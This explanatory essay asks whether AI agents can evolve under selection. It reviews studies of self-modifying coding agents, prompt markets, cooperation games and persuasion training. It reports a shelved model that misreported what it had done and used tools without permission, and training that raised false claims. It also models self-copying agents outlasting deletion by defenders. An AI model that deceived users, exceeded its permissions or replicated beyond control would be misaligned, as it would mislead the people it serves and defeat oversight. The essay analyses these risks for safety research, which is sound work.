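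Training makes a huge number of small adjustments to one existing model, so it is closer to learning than to reproduction over generations. The engineer Eric Drexler, whom Boudry quotes, makes the related point that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, designs and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures".

Running agents are the most numerous population. A company can start a million copies of a model, but if they all come from the same file and stop when their tasks end, they are a single generation with no descendants. An agent would have descendants if it could save what it has learned and start new agents that use it. The ecosystem scenario would most likely begin in this population, and Rana and Singh's list applies best to it.

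### The model that OpenAI shelved

Boudry thinks customers, regulators and companies already select for well-behaved AI. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to align them better (to make them do what people want). A small test came in September 2026, when OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

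The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it had become worse in two ways: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

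OpenAI gave up a more capable model because it misbehaved, which counts against the view that competition leaves developers no choice. But OpenAI's staff rejected the model before any customer could, so they selected against it as a breeder would, and the market played no direct part. OpenAI may have expected customers to dislike an agent that lied about its work. In that case, rejecting the model served both safety and profit, and the decision is little evidence of what happens when the two conflict. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had a new model to sell.

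The case also gives Müller and colleagues some support. OpenAI presumably didn't want a model that deceived users and exceeded its instructions, yet both problems grew worse as the model became more capable. One model isn't enough to establish a trend, and the greater capability may not have caused either problem.

It also complicates Boudry's claim that a language model's future doesn't depend on how successfully it deceives anyone. He was writing about models already in use, but before release, a model's future depends on its test results. OpenAI might have released GPT-6.1 Astra if its dishonesty had been harder to detect. Rejecting a version keeps the problem out of later ones only if developers find and remove its cause. If they keep the same methods and adjust the model until it passes, they may be selecting for subtler dishonesty.

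Zeff describes the cancellation as a rare case. That could mean most models are safe enough to release, or that companies seldom cancel a release over safety concerns. To find out whether the market itself selects for safety, researchers would have to follow several developers over many releases and see whether the safer developers gained customers, especially when their models were less capable.

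## What happens when AI agents are copied, varied and selected?

Following real developers over many releases would take years, but researchers can put programs through selection inside a computer in hours or weeks. They were doing so long before language models existed.

Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a short program that only copied itself, and released it in a simulated computer called Tierra. The system occasionally changed an instruction at random, and removed old programs when the memory filled up. Ray set no goal, so the programs that copied themselves most successfully became more common. Some programs soon lost their own copying instructions and ran their neighbours' instead. These parasites were shorter, so they took less time to copy. Other programs evolved resistance to them, and some even captured the parasites' processing time. Boudry also lists deception and arms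 races among the results that nobody had designed.

Ray had to write the first self-copying program himself, but "Computational Life", a 2024 study by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, started without one. They filled a "soup" with short random programs, then repeatedly joined two of them, ran the pair as one program and split it again. While running, the programs could overwrite themselves and each other. In many runs, a program that copied itself eventually appeared and took over the soup. This could happen even without random mutation, because the programs created new variants by rewriting one another.

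People built both of these worlds but didn't choose which programs would reproduce. The programs were tiny, however, and had little to do except copy themselves. Experiments with AI agents use far more capable programs, but so far people have kept control of the test that determines which ones reproduce.

### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave populations of 20 agents long arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives before each problem. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, its replacement received a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

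Claude rewrote the prompts without knowing the rules of the market. The agents didn't know the rules either, had no memory and received no feedback, so any adaptation had to come from selection or from Claude's rewriting, not from agents planning how to make money.

One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% in the first round to 94% in the last. The other market had no fines but charged 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote. Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and one late prompt included the line "Silence is mandatory". Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and got more answers right, so selection against long answers also selected against correct ones.

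In a third population, where the researchers removed two agents at random each round, average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise wasn't statistically significant with only ten runs, but it may mean that Claude tends to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them. This tendency would belong to the transmission part of the Price equation. It could explain some of the improvement in the market with fines, and selection would have had to overcome it in the market that charged for tokens.

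The changes were very fast. In the market with fines, about 19 agents per run went bankrupt and were replaced, roughly one generation in a population of 20. The other market had about two and a half generations. Yudkowsky's gene with a 3% advantage needed 768 generations to spread, but here the prompts differed greatly and the worst agents went bankrupt within a few rounds. An experiment this short can show selection with inheritance, but not how much change would build up over hundreds of generations.

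The collapse in accuracy also depended on a market in which agents were paid for wrong answers. Customers who checked the answers would stop buying them. Pilgrim and colleagues accept this, but point out that most real AI systems limit or charge for tokens, and that in some fields people can't check the answers or don't bother. Their market is a simulation, so it doesn't measure how strong such selection is among agents that companies use. Measuring that would require records of which prompts companies copied, changed and dropped, and why.

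### Agents that rewrite their own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed a "Gödel machine", an AI that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system works on coding agents, each of which consists of a language model and the code that tells the model how to use its tools. The model never changes, but the agents can edit the code:

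1. The system picks a parent from an archive, which at first contains a single agent. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to be picked.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and makes it in a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

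After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned, for example, to edit single lines instead of rewriting whole files, and to try a task several times and choose the best attempt. The 80 rounds produced 80 agents but far fewer than 80 generations, because many of the agents were siblings or cousins.

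This system archives its agents, so it can return to a weak one many rounds later, whereas a lineage that dies out in nature is gone. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, the agents improved less.

The improvements were in the code that agents inherit, so they should still work with a different model. When the researchers tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original code solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved code solved 59.5%.

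Several later systems change how parents are chosen or what they can learn from. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the combined results of that agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A solves six tasks out of ten, but A and its descendants together solve only 20 out of 50. Agent B solves five out of ten, but B and its descendants together solve 35 out of 50. If A and B have equally many children, the Darwin Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose A as the next parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B.

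Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, also let an agent study how an agent from another line attempted the same task. After 24 self-modifications, their best agent solved 93.2% of a set of 60 Polyglot tasks, up from 50.8%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same model and the same number of changes. Without the comparisons between lines, the Mendel Gödel Machine reached only 74.6%. Bacteria similarly pick up useful genes from unrelated bacteria, but the agent has to work out for itself what the other agent did well.

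The agents that had evolved on Polyglot then took a harder test, SWE-bench Pro. The original agent had solved 16.7% of the tasks, the Mendel agent solved 26.7%, and the Huxley agent solved only 13.3%. Selection on one test therefore doesn't always produce agents that are better in general. Runs are expensive, and Liu and colleagues could afford few repeats, so some of the gap between the two systems may be due to luck.

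*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes the group as the unit of evolution in its system. The system solved 71.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that used the same models and produced about as many agents. It ranks agents individually by their scores and by how unusual they are, and pairs the top two. Each reads the other's records and produces one child, and the children enter the archive separately. The pair shares what it has learned but doesn't survive or reproduce as a unit, so this isn't group selection in the sense used by biologists.

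In all these systems, people designed the procedure by which a parent works out what to change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let the agents edit that procedure too. Some agents evolved while working on two jobs, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards for training robots. The researchers then gave them a new job, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, the evolved agents had typically produced descendants that scored 0.63. The original agent's descendants typically scored zero, as both kinds of agent had at the start. (The original agent's zero was a failure to give its answers in the required format, so it doesn't mean that the model knew nothing about mathematics.)

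Nearly all of this advantage came from the procedure for making changes. With that procedure but none of the evolved agents' code for doing tasks, the score still rose by 0.62. The evolved agents had begun to keep notes and track which changes worked. They had inherited a better way of producing variation. Genes can also affect how variation is produced, but they usually improve it only slowly.

### Why people are still the breeders

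Müller and colleagues think systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine are getting closer to the ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises without human control. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the tests that determine which agents reproduce. He compares the Darwin Gödel Machine to a corn breeder, and Tierra to bacteria evolving under antibiotics.

Boudry is right about the systems built so far. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that was very good at copying itself but couldn't solve programming tasks would leave few or no descendants, though it would have done well in Tierra. The system also runs the agents in isolation and doesn't let them change the rules for choosing parents. Even the hyperagents can't change them in the main experiments, partly for safety, although the researchers report early trials in which agents did.

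But breeders can get traits they didn't mean to select for, as happened in the arithmetic market. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a test leaves out safety, repeated selection on that test could make agents less safe. They found no sign of harmful behaviour in their own agents, which had mostly become better at coding.

### Do agents evolve to cooperate?

A programming test scores each agent separately. In a society, an agent's success also depends on how others behave, and selection could favour either generosity or selfishness. Vallinder and Hughes studied this with a "donor game" in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Twelve agents start with 10 units of money each and play for 12 rounds. In every round the agents form pairs, and one member of each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives double the amount. Agents would end with an average of 30,720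 units if everyone always gave everything, and 10 if nobody gave anything. But an agent keeps more by giving less, whatever the others do.

After the game, the six richest agents survive. Six new ones read the survivors' strategies, each about a sentence long, and write their own. This continues for ten generations. Each run has only one group, so selection between groups can't help generous agents. They survive only if others reward their generosity, which donors can do because they see how much the recipient gave in the previous round. Donors can also see how the recipient's earlier partner behaved, and so on for up to three rounds.

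The results depended on the model. Agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in three of five runs. Those three runs started with average donations of 50% to 54%, while the other two started at 44% and 47%, so a small initial difference may have decided the outcome. Cooperation among GPT-4o agents declined in all five runs. Cooperation among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents rose in some runs before collapsing.

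Because punishment helps people cooperate, another version of the experiment let donors pay to take money from a recipient. Claude agents did better with this option, although they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14% and ended up much poorer.

It isn't clear how much of this was due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model's own biases may therefore have shaped the strategies it wrote. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule this out. A population whose survivors were chosen at random, like the one in the arithmetic experiment, would have helped separate the two explanations.

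Later studies have used newer models but different games, so they don't repeat this experiment. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a tendency to cooperate persisted under selection among 12 agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) covers larger populations, in which less successful users imitate more successful ones over 2,000 generations. The study of 12 agents cites work on hundreds of agents in which newer models made outcomes worse for society. The results could differ because of the population size, the games or the models.

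Variation is also more limited in the larger study, where a mutation replaces a user's model or general attitude with another from a fixed list. Selection can change which combinations are common, but it can't add anything to the list, even over 2,000 generations. Agents in the donor game could write strategies that no earlier agent had used, although the game had only ten generations.

### Models trained to win

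In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how learning to please an audience affects a model's honesty. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. They wrote two versions of each, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on its winning versions. In the method shown here, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

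The table shows how often the trained model beat the untrained version, and how often another AI model found false or misleading claims in the trained model's messages.

| Setting and model | Contests won after training | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
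| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, despite instructions to the models to be truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description hadn't mentioned silicone. Populist rhetoric in the election statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Posts that encouraged harmful behaviour became slightly more common for both models.

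The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's disinformation fell. The paper also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, but these come from different training methods, and the method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The results do support a link between training for approval and dishonesty, but most of the absolute changes are small. The gains in persuasion carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 choices.

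El and Zou optimised models for competitive success, not reproduction. They adjusted one model at a time, and no model had offspring or went out of use because it lost. Selection among models would occur if several companies trained models this way and developers based their next models on the ones that sold best. Even then, the experiment wouldn't show that false claims win customers, because the claims may only accompany something else that does, such as confident or detailed writing.

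### Why copying isn't enough

None of these experiments combines capable agents, many generations and selection that people don't control.

| Experiment | What is copied | Source of variation | What decides who reproduces | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Short programs | Mostly random changes | Success at self-copying | Many generations |
| Arithmetic market | Prompts | Rewriting by a model | Profit, under rules that people set | One to two and a half generations |
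| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's code | The agent's own edits | Scores on tests that people chose | 80 new agents |
| Donor game | Short strategies | Rewriting by new agents | Money at the end of the game | Ten generations |

Outside these experiments, some AI systems have copied themselves in tests. Müller and colleagues write that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

Selection cannot act on AI agents that are exact copies of each other, though they could still do harm, as Drexler's replicators could. If the copies differ in heritable ways, they can be much harder to stop.

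Suppose each copy of an AI agent makes three new ones before it stops, and defenders delete 70% of the new copies. A population of 1,000 then shrinks by a tenth per round, leaving about five copies after 50 rounds. Now suppose one copy has a heritable change that lets 40% of its offspring survive instead of 30%. Its line grows by a fifth per round and has about 9,000 members after 50 rounds.

### Learning as a source of variation

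In all the AI experiments above, the agents or the researchers' models wrote the changes on purpose, and the computer then copied the new version perfectly. Software can therefore vary enough to evolve even though computers can detect and correct copying errors. Encrypting the instructions wouldn't prevent this if the system could decrypt them, make a change and encrypt them again.

The same reasoning applies to any system that learns. A thousand identical agents with different jobs will develop different memories and habits. Error correction preserves those differences as faithfully as the original, because it doesn't filter out dangerous changes and keep only the useful ones. Learning can also produce useful variants much faster than random mutation. On this view, people can't rely on accurate copying to stop AI systems from evolving as long as those systems learn and copy themselves.

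This is a good objection to relying on error correction, but it doesn't follow that evolution is unavoidable. If every new agent starts from the same approved file, as Shulman's emulations would after each task, what earlier agents learned is lost. A developer could also have each computer run only versions that match an approved one, which would block learned changes as well as accidental ones. Pooling what all the agents learn into one shared version would leave less variation between them, though that version could still change in unwanted ways.

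Even agents that learn a great deal remain under a breeder's control if people decide which memories to pass on. The systems that changed most in these experiments changed only their prompts or code, not the underlying model. Zhang and colleagues note that the model's abilities limit what the Darwin Gödel Machine can achieve, but they hope future versions will be able to retrain the model.

The safeguards make agents less useful. An agent that forgets everything after each task can't get to know a customer or learn from its mistakes, and customers may prefer one that can. Developers could let agents keep what they learn but not create new agents, or let them create new agents only after someone has checked what they will pass on. Checking becomes harder as the agents' memories grow, especially if the agents change faster than people can read the changes.
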